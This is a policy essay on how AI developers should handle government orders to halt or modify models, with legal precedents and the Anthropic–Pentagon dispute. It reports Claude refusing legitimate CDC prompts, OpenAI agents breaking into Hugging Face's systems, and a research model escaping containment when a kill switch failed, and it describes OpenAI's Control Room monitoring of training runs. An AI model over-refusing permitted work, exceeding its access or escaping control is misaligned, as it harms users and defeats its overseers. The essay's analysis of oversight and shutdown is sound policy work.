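A manifest-illegality exception seems like a sensible compromise, since the developer would obey nearly every order and refuse only outrageous ones. The idea comes from the law on soldiers who commit crimes under orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, excuses such a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. According to the text in the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order*, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

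The article was a compromise. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* explains that some governments wanted to allow no excuse, while others, chiefly the United States, worried about soldiers who had to choose between disobedience and a possible crime without time to study the law. American military law is also meant to protect those soldiers. They don't have to screen orders for doubtful points of law, but they must refuse clearly illegal ones, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people, according to the manual quoted in Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*. The defence of superior orders depends on whether "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful, as Lawfare notes.

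Bassok shows that courts have combined two different tests for manifest unlawfulness: whether the illegality is obvious to an ordinary person who thinks about it, and whether the order is morally repulsive. The best-known wording of the second test comes from an Israeli court-martial in the 1950s, whose judges wrote that manifest unlawfulness should "fly like a black flag above the order given". If a major tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by 10 miles an hour to get back for a routine activity, the order is obviously illegal but hardly repulsive, so the driver should refuse under the first test and obey under the second.

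Lawyers can make the first test almost useless. For at least three years, until Israel's Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2005, Israeli soldiers could ask a Palestinian to approach a neighbour's house and tell a suspected terrorist to come out. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved the procedure, so a soldier who thought it wrong to put a bystander in such danger could hardly call the order obviously illegal. Lawyers will normally draft a government department's halt orders too, so most of those orders will appear at least as lawful.

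People can also disagree about cases that each side considers obvious. Many commentators denounced American strikes on suspected drug boats as unlawful, but an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026) argued that the orders were lawful and that troops would disobey them "at their peril".

The exception would not have applied to Lutnick's letter. Harvard Law Review called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and an order whose legality scholars have to debate is, almost by definition, not manifestly illegal. It wasn't morally repulsive either, since Lutnick gave a security reason and asked only for a commercial product to be restricted. The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the three blocks on Grok fall far short of either standard.

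Several of the worst demands on telephone companies would have failed a simpler check. Qwest reportedly received a request with no legal authority behind it, and one of the letters to the carriers relied on an official who couldn't issue the certification. A careful clerk could have found both problems without deciding whether the demands were outrageous. The judge in *Hepting* applied something like a manifest-illegality exception to AT&T, but only years after the company had allegedly started helping the government.

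The black-flag test might apply to some internet shutdowns, particularly if an operator knew that soldiers were killing protesters and that the government wanted to hide the killings. Vodafone's case in Egypt is less clear. Customers could reasonably find it repulsive that the authorities made the company send their propaganda, but the authorities relied on emergency powers.

Military law was written for people who might be ordered to kill. A halt order usually requires a company to do something it could legally choose to do anyway, so if the order is illegal, the problem almost always lies in the official's powers or motives, which a soldier doesn't have to investigate. The reasons for trusting a commander also apply poorly to a developer, who often knows more about the danger than the official does and is not under fire.

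An exception that catches few bad orders may still be worth having if it is quick to apply and rarely leads to wrongful refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it caught one bad order in twenty, took an hour to apply and never led to a wrongful refusal. With the other starting values unchanged, its break-even point would be about $21.6 million an hour, slightly higher than the full review's. But it would prevent only a twelfth as much wrongful harm as the full review would. The exception is useful against an order to keep a model off until the company fires the governor's critics, but it offers little protection against an ordinary mistake.

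### Which design suits which order

When a system is out of control, the developer should switch it off first and check the order afterwards. Suppose the system's agents are breaking into other companies' computers, and someone claiming to be a government official orders the developer to stop them. Staff can telephone the official's office while the system is down. If the order is forged, an hour's outage would cost $1 million in the invented example, which is small compared with the damage a spreading attack might do. This is close to executing the order automatically, and the developer's own engineers should also switch the system off if they notice the problem before the government does.

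Systems that control physical equipment are an exception. Perez points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release operators are trying to prevent. A developer in that position should begin a safe shutdown at once, but that may not mean cutting the power.

When the risk of misuse is disputed, as it was in June, the developer should check that the order is valid on its face and comply, and an independent reviewer who understands the technology should then decide the matter within days. The developer should give the reviewer its evidence but shouldn't make the final decision about its own product. If waiting a day would be safe, the review should come before the shutdown.

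In such a dispute, *H* should include only the harm that the model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic's tests on other models suggest that Amazon's jailbreak added close to zero harm. But officials had no independent confirmation of this when they acted, and they worried about worse jailbreaks to come. Anthropic was probably right to obey the letter, given the criminal penalties and how little it knew about the government's evidence. Obeying was harder to justify as a policy for protecting the public, because there was no fast, independent appeal.

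Developers should treat political demands differently depending on their form and the country. If an official phones to ask a developer to withdraw a chatbot that criticises the government, the developer can ask for a written order and keep the service running. If the written order contains a plainly improper condition, the manifest-illegality exception applies. If the order gives a legitimate-sounding reason that the developer suspects is false, and independent courts can rule within days, the developer should usually comply and sue.

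In a country without such courts, a wrongful outage may never end. If the model is only answering questions about an election, leaving it on for another day also does very little harm, so the balance of harms favours a full review of the merits even if the developer is mediocre at spotting bad orders. The developer may still be unable to act on its conclusion. Telenor objected to the orders it received in Myanmar, but the army could arrest its employees there. A developer that expects similar orders would do well to consider this before it opens an office.

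## Carrying out an order no more broadly than it requires

A developer that has decided to obey a halt order still has to choose how to carry it out. Even if its only role is to execute the order, its engineers must turn a phrase such as "suspend access for foreign users" into changes on particular servers, and several changes may fit. The company breaks the law if the change they choose is too narrow, and cuts off people the official never meant to affect if it is too broad.

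*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of how developers can respond when they discover a danger in their own hosted model after release, though it did not deal with government orders. The options are limits on users, on how often people can use the model, on its capabilities and on its applications, with shutdown as the most drastic. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats this scheme and stresses that a developer also needs continuous logging and thresholds for acting. A company acting on its own can pick whichever response best fits the danger, but under an order it has less freedom and should look for the narrowest response that reliably does what the official demanded.

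### From one account to the whole model

The narrowest response is to suspend named accounts. To do this, the developer needs reliable account records and a way to end open sessions. Suspension fails if the person opens another account or reaches the model through somebody else's app. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users of such apps are harder to identify than paying customers, and that finding them may require identity checks and data sharing by the app's owner.

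A developer can block a country by internet address, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, although people with VPNs will get around it. Blocking a class of people defined by nationality or profession is much harder, because the developer must already have collected that information. A developer can also keep an allowlist of vetted customers who stay connected when everyone else loses access. But in one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company cuts off even its vetted customers because attackers could break into their accounts and carry on from there.

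Disabling a capability can be quick if it depends on a separate tool. For example, disconnecting a model from its web browser stops it from browsing. A skill the model learned in training, such as finding software flaws, is harder to remove, because the usual method of retraining on human feedback steers the model away from dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability intact. A developer in a hurry will therefore rely on filters. It must have built them beforehand, and they will miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones.

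Slowing the service requires metering each customer's use and works best when the harm depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts and finds that users can now run agents almost continuously, including for a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers. A limit helps little when a single answer is dangerous, or when an attacker can spread requests over many accounts.

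Routing requests to an older model lets customers keep working if that model is still running and has spare capacity. Anthropic already did this for individual Fable requests that its safeguards blocked. If the older model has the same flaw, the method fails and the developer may have to withdraw several versions.

To stop a model entirely, the developer must know every place where it runs. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check for alternative model names, fallback rules and outside services that might still send requests to the suspended models. Stopping the model entirely is therefore the safest way to comply with an uncertain order only if the developer has kept good records.

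### Scoping the June order

Lutnick's restriction depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic said it could not verify in real time. Even checking passports would sometimes have misclassified users, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents and refugees as US persons.

Anthropic's staff were probably the easiest group to sort, because American employers have to record whether a new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another right to work. Individual subscribers would have had to supply new information. Business customers would have had to vouch for their employees, and the cloud companies that offered Fable would have had to apply the same checks to customers Anthropic might not know.

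No developer has published how long such steps take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Narrower response | What Anthropic would have needed | Rough time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off its own foreign staff | Employment records linked to staff permissions | Hours | Outside users stay connected |
| Block foreign internet addresses | The location of each connection | Hours | Foreigners in the US, and anyone with a VPN |
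| Ask users to declare their status | A new login screen and new terms | Days | False declarations |
| Let businesses certify their US staff | Signed undertakings and separate logins | Days to weeks | Customers' mistakes, and apps open to the public |
| Check every user's documents | A verification firm and privacy safeguards | Weeks or months | Forgeries, and users who refuse |

None of these would have satisfied the letter on Friday evening. The law firm Steptoe noted that Anthropic could have kept the models available by obtaining licences for all the affected foreign nationals, but the export office's presumption of denial made that unrealistic.

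The penalties made delay risky. Under section 4819, a person who wilfully violates the export control statute faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation can reach the greater of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. The government could have argued that every foreign customer's session after 5:21 pm was a separate violation. In that case, the maximum civil penalty for an hour with 1,000 such sessions would have been at least $300 million. But the government would first have had to show that remote use of a model is an export, which was far from certain, and it would almost certainly not have sought anything like that sum from a company that was plainly working to comply.

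Anthropic's risk under the criminal provision probably grew during the evening. A short delay while engineers work out how to cut off access looks like compliance, but keeping the service running after the company's lawyers have read the letter starts to look wilful. Cutting off American customers, by contrast, mainly exposed Anthropic to complaints, refunds and perhaps claims for breach of contract, so a cautious lawyer would have advised the company to cut off everyone.

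This explains the first night better than the next eighteen days. Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans, so the company could in principle have reopened the models to businesses that had verified their staff. As far as the public record shows, it waited for the government's permission instead. It may have had good reasons, since one mistake could have wrecked the talks and officials had wanted both models down from the start. But it could no longer cite a lack of time, at least for a small group of customers.

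Maldonado argues that the settlement proves narrower options existed, because Mythos 5 came back first for about 100 vetted American institutions. She would also have had Anthropic add safeguards around exploit-writing while it worked on a fix. These were options for the government more than for the company. The Mythos arrangement depended on Lutnick's exemption for foreign employees, which Anthropic could not have granted itself. The company might also have been able, within hours, to send every security-related coding request to Opus 4.8. That would have dealt with much of the reported danger, but foreign nationals would still have been using the rest of Fable, in breach of the letter.

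Officials could have allowed a much narrower halt by basing the order on the flaw instead of the users' nationality. A developer that receives a poorly targeted order can still help officials correct it by complying broadly at first and sending a written proposal the same evening. The proposal could ask, for instance, whether a business's signed statement would be enough proof of its staff's nationality.

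### What a sudden stop can break

Agents are the most awkward users to cut off, because they may be in the middle of a task. If the model stops while an agent is moving a company's customer records from one database to another, some records may end up in both and some in neither. Any program the agent has started may also keep running unsupervised. If the order leaves time, the developer can refuse new tasks and give existing ones a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point. An order that takes effect immediately may not allow this, so agents should save their progress regularly and their owners should have a way to take over.

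Hospitals and other safety-critical customers need an alternative in place before a halt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and recommend that contracts require customers to have a fallback plan. They also warn that in some settings it may be safer not to rely on an AI model at all. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos, it kept its other models available, which must have helped many customers. But Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a customer may need to review its data rules and test the replacement before switching. A hospital that had never tried Opus 4.8 for a particular task could hardly finish that review and testing on a Friday night.

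The developer should also avoid destroying anything. *Deployment corrections* lists decommissioning a model, by deleting its data or destroying equipment, as one form of shutdown. A halt order doesn't normally require that, and deletion would make the effects of a wrongful order permanent. It would also remove evidence that the company, the government or a court might need. Routine deletion can destroy such evidence by accident. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable. If it deleted that data on the thirtieth day, its records from the launch on 9 June would have started to disappear on 9 July, just over a week after the model returned. In a longer halt, Anthropic would have needed to suspend deletion and limit who could read the saved conversations.

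O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling safety-critical customers about a halt first and explaining their alternatives, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. A useful notice would state which models and users the halt affects, when it started, whether an official ordered it, and what else customers can use. Without knowing whether an official ordered the halt, a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not easily tell whom to sue.

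The government will want proof that the halt happened. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when they suspended access and which substitute they used. A developer could keep similar records and send officials the time of the last output, the results of test requests through each platform, and a list of any exceptions. Officials should also test the service themselves, since the Italian regulators who opened DeepSeek's website learned more from that than from the company's assurances.

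### Turning the model back on

Engineers can rarely restore a large service all at once. On 11 December 2024, a faulty internal change took down or badly degraded all of OpenAI's services. The API had substantially recovered by 5:36 pm Pacific time, but the last models did not fully recover until 7:38 pm. An orderly halt might be easier to reverse than this accident, but a hospital that relies on the system still should not expect normal service as soon as an official lifts the order.

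Restarting a halted system also needs conditions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and a very high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also suggest that service contracts allow exceptions to promised uptime, so that developers don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early. These rules are sensible when the developer has confirmed the flaw itself. After a disputed order, the government should also have to state what test the model must pass, or the developer could spend weeks fixing something the government didn't object to.

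Anthropic restored Fable in stages, first on its own services and then through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Until 7 July, most paying subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, after which they needed separate credits. Anthropic didn't present this limit as a safety measure, but a similar cap would let a developer watch for problems before demand returned to normal.

### How quickly a company can stop a model

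OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a much faster kind of halt. A central system tracks every job running a model across the company's research computers, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built this internal control to deal with its own safety and security concerns, and did not present it as a way of carrying out a state order.

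According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), one AI system monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks the model for output, the server checks its permission and refuses. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because servers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

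If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request that depends on it. This is a good design for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money. It would be riskier for a public service, because anyone who could disable the control system could also cut off every hospital using the model. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for withdrawal and emergencies. The 35-second figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could remove ChatGPT from one group of users.

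Shutdown time is also measured only from the moment somebody decides to act. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply in June. It hasn't published a breakdown, but reading the letter and deciding whom it covered may well have taken longer than changing the servers. If so, a faster switch would have saved few of those hours.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with different protections. OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company announced the pause in August, smaller training and evaluation continued, but its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, remained on hold. The pause was voluntary and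 didn't affect a public service, but it is a recent example of a company halting only part of its work.

### A drill

A company can find out whether it could carry out a halt order by rehearsing one on a test copy of its model. It would need to prepare these things first:

1. A list of every route to the model, including cloud partners, internal tools and old model names, with someone to call at each partner.
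2. Separate switches for accounts, regions, capabilities, speed and the whole model.
3. A person on call at all hours who can order a halt, and a deputy. O'Brien and colleagues describe a dangerous failure at five in the morning, when the chief executive is asleep and the security team's leader uses written authority to shut the model down.
4. Tested alternatives for safety-critical customers, and the order in which staff will contact them.
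5. An instruction that stops the routine deletion of weights and logs as soon as a halt begins.
6. Draft notices for customers and a standard report for the government.

The exercise could begin with a mock letter, sent late on a Friday, that restricts access for a group the company has never had to identify, such as foreign nationals or members of one profession. The staff on duty check the letter, decide what it covers and carry it out. Meanwhile, colleagues who don't know their plan try to use the model through every route on the list.

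A shutdown drill fails if anyone covered by the order can still get an answer, perhaps through a cloud partner or an old model name. It also fails if customers outside the order lose service. OpenAI had an accident like this in July 2025, when a faulty change to a system that mainly handled low-priority work also disrupted one of its public models and ChatGPT's search. Engineers may also discover that the shutdown switch doesn't work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment.

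Other failures are less dramatic. Two lawyers may read the order differently, with nobody to settle the matter, or the logs may not show when the last output left the servers. A hospital's backup may depend on the same model under another name. If the engineers can stop the test copy but can't restore it quickly, the real model could stay offline long after the government has withdrawn a mistaken order.

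## Orders to change a system instead of stopping it

An engineer can prove that a model is off by sending a request and getting no answer, but it is much harder to show that a model has changed in the way an official wanted. If an official orders a developer to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, the developer's staff must decide what counts as help, since an attacker and a repair team can ask the same question about a software flaw. They must also choose between a filter and retraining, and decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block.

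This leaves the developer a lot to decide. For example, a hypothetical model receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. One filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, so it misses 10 dangerous requests and refuses 19,980 harmless ones. A stricter filter catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 10%, so it misses one dangerous request and refuses 99,900 harmless ones. The developer could arguably comply with the order by using either filter, and the choice affects tens of thousands of requests a day.

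*Mississippi v. Johnson* defines a ministerial duty as one that leaves nothing to decide. A developer ordered to change a system can treat making the change as a ministerial duty, but it still has a great deal to decide about how to make it, even if it has no wish to second-guess the government.

Officials can narrow the developer's discretion by specifying a result instead of a method. Italy's privacy regulator did this in 2023 when it gave OpenAI a list of conditions and left the engineering to the company. An order about hacking could set test requests, a pass mark and a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse. But a model can pass a fixed test and still fail on requests the test leaves out, and the developer will usually have a better idea than officials of what those requests are.

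Changing a system also takes more work than stopping it. Engineers can stop a hosted model with a few commands if they have prepared for it, but retraining one may take specialists weeks. So an order to modify a system raises the question, which Apple has faced twice, of whether a government can make a company's staff build something they think should not exist.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and consented to a search. The phone had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the auto-erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

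Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. The leading precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavily the order burdened it, and whether investigators needed its help.

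The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had designed the lock and only it could sign software that the phone would accept. Prosecutors said Apple could keep the new software on its own premises, restrict it to this one phone and destroy it afterwards. They had a warrant and the owner's consent, so they argued that the search would not violate anyone's privacy rights.

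Apple answered that the telephone company had only needed to use equipment it already had, while Apple would have to create a product, which it estimated would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had chosen not to give officials this power when it passed CALEA, the wiretap law, and that making engineers write code against their beliefs was compelled speech. Apple also doubted the software would stay limited to one phone. Manhattan's district attorney had already said his office held about 175 locked Apple devices.

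A few weeks of work is a modest burden for a company of Apple's size, so the government had the better argument on burden. Apple was more persuasive on whether Congress had authorised the order. On 29 February, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone in a drug case. He reasoned that the government could not use the All Writs Act to obtain a power that Congress had considered and withheld. Apple already knew how to get past the older software on the Brooklyn phone, so the request Orenstein rejected was less demanding than the one in California.

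No appeals court settled the question. On 21 March, the day before a hearing in the California case, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped its demand. In 2018 the Justice Department's Inspector General found that poor communication inside the FBI had delayed its search for a technical solution. When the government told the court it needed Apple's help, some FBI units had not yet properly looked for an alternative.

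### The British notice

In Britain, the Home Secretary can order changes to a system under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 by issuing a technical capability notice, which requires a company to remain able to give the authorities data when they have a warrant. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, but it may not reveal that the notice exists.

In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had served such a notice on Apple in January. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's iCloud backups so that Apple has no key. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple couldn't comply without redesigning the feature for everyone who used it.

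Ordered to change the setting, Apple instead stopped offering it to new users in Britain on 21 February. This made British users' backups accessible with a warrant but did not change access to backups elsewhere. Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in April rejected the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret.

American officials objected as well. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users' data. That was the publicly known position at the end of 2025, and the secrecy rule means a later change could easily go unannounced.

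Apple's withdrawal of the setting suggests that AI developers who object to a change can sometimes offer to stop the service instead. They wouldn't be overruling the government on public safety, because they wouldn't be insisting on running the unmodified system, and their engineers wouldn't have to build something they object to. But this compromise hurts customers, as it did the British users who lost a security feature that many of them had good reason to want.

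### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Unlike both Apple disputes, which began with a legal command, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract term. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person making the decision.

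In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

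Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 pm on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry, to compel the company to supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the department needed its models.

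Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both men still expected Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the military found a replacement. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

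Anthropic was free to refuse the clause, because a contract term binds only a company that agrees to it. The department was equally free to change suppliers, even under the March injunction in which Lin (2026), the federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures. The Defense Production Act would have turned the clause into a legal command, but Hegseth didn't use it, so no court decided whether the act can force a company to supply a product on terms the company has rejected. The litigation is about how severely a government may punish a company that refuses.

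### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it notice and a chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She set aside that designation, the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors.

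The government did worse on its evidence than on its authority to choose suppliers. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the friendly email of 4 March and later talks about using Mythos in government were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, they ruled two to one against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

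Judge Katsas, who had also written the *Changji Esquel* opinion, held that the second statute was broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and he read it as requiring no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to persuade the department.

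Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

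The two rulings can coexist because the statutes define their terms differently, but they are hard to reconcile on motive. Katsas's distinction between a refused contract term and protected speech is a good reason to let a department drop a supplier. It would be a much weaker justification for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which Lin had struck down and Katsas was not reviewing. Henderson's concern is also practical, because a developer that sells to the government cannot safely bargain over safeguards if refusing a clause is enough to make it a security risk.

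Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the broader statute, while Lin's March injunction blocks the other measures. The government's appeal against that injunction was still open in October.

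Congress may settle part of the dispute. According to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a defence bill under discussion in July contained language barring officials from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### The fear of a switch in the vendor's hands

The government mainly argued that a vendor able to restrict its model could disable it during a military operation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might do this if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". One of his reasons was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told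 the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The technical evidence strongly contradicted the memorandum. Once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the memorandum's claim in its arguments before Lin.

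Katsas accepted a different version of the fear, that Anthropic can shape how each new Claude model behaves because it trains the model, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him describing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

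This worry is reasonable because a model can refuse legitimate work without anyone intending it to. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The department tests each new model before using it, but testers can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. A vendor could also decline to supply the next version.

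However, any supplier of advanced models could cause the same problems, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The worry supports thorough testing, a second supplier and a guaranteed transition period more than it supports singling out one company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor.

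Conflicting aims within government also complicate the case for halt orders. A government that wants to be able to stop a dangerous model will want the developer to keep control of it, but its military will want a copy that no developer can alter or disable. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from public use within hours of Lutnick's letter, but it could not have done the same to a Claude model already running on the Pentagon's systems. A halt order for those systems would have to go to the department or the contractor operating the model.

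### Orders that add safeguards and orders that remove them

Developers will often be more willing to add a safeguard than to remove one, and they have reasons beyond personal preference. Adding a filter usually harms customers by giving them fewer useful answers, but they will notice and complain, and engineers can relax the filter later. Removing one may harm people who have never used the model. A government that has received an unrestricted copy can also keep it even if a court later finds the order unlawful.

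Developers should not decide whether to obey an order based only on whether it adds or removes a safeguard. An official could describe a block on questions about a massacre as a safety filter. Overly cautious filters can also do harm, and in the CDC case relaxing a restriction was clearly right.

A developer can guard against following its own preferences by asking whether it would accept the same reason from someone it disagreed with. If a company refuses to remove a filter because officials haven't shown that removal is safe, it should require the same evidence of itself before relaxing a filter for commercial reasons. The company's refusal is more believable if it published its limits before the dispute and applies them to customers it likes. It should also be willing to let outsiders test any factual claim its refusal depends on.

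One of Anthropic's two refusals meets that last test better than the other. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is a factual question, and an independent trial could measure its error rate. Anthropic's engineers have relevant expertise, and the department could in principle prove them wrong. The objection to mass surveillance is also partly factual, but it rests mainly on a view that the law permits too much. An AI company knows no more about that than other citizens do, and Congress should decide it. Anthropic was still entitled to decline the contract, as any seller is, but it could not claim the same deference for its judgment on surveillance.

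Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but by his own account the Pentagon had many other vendors. The accusation would be a serious objection if the company were the only supplier, because its terms would then prevent the military from doing something the law allowed. The objection becomes stronger as the number of capable suppliers falls, and a developer that is the only source of a vital system should expect Congress to limit its freedom to choose its terms.

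A company can't simply decline a legal order as it can a contract offer, so orders need a different approach. If a valid order adds a safeguard and states a clear result, the developer should normally comply and contest it afterwards, as it would with a halt order. If the order removes a safeguard, the developer should ask a court to rule before handing anything over, unless the government can show that the delay itself is dangerous. In the San Bernardino case, the attackers were dead and investigators were looking for evidence more than two months after the attack, so it was reasonable to spend a few weeks finding out in court whether the order was lawful. A military unit whose software won't work during a battle because of a built-in restriction could not wait that long, so such restrictions should be settled when the contract is signed.

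### When a halt buys a change

An official who lacks the power to order a change can sometimes get one by ordering a halt and setting conditions for lifting it, as in the June settlement with Anthropic. This is acceptable when the condition fixes the danger that justified the halt. Without such conditions, a regulator would have to keep the model off or allow it back with the fault unrepaired. It is a problem when officials also ask for something beyond that fix, as they did in June with the promises about later models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government negotiated these terms privately, leaving other companies no guidance, and that an order with no expiry date could become an "open-ended bargaining chip".

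A developer in that position has a strong incentive to agree to whatever will restore its service, including changes that no law could have compelled. It can protect itself a little by asking officials to state in writing which changes would end the halt and what danger each one addresses. It should put any further commitments in a separate document, so that a court or a later administration can tell which ones were needed to make the model safe.

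## Writing a shutdown law

Officials could bargain privately over Fable partly because no American statute sets out when the government may halt an AI model, or what its developer must do to have the halt lifted. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would supply some of those rules. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor.

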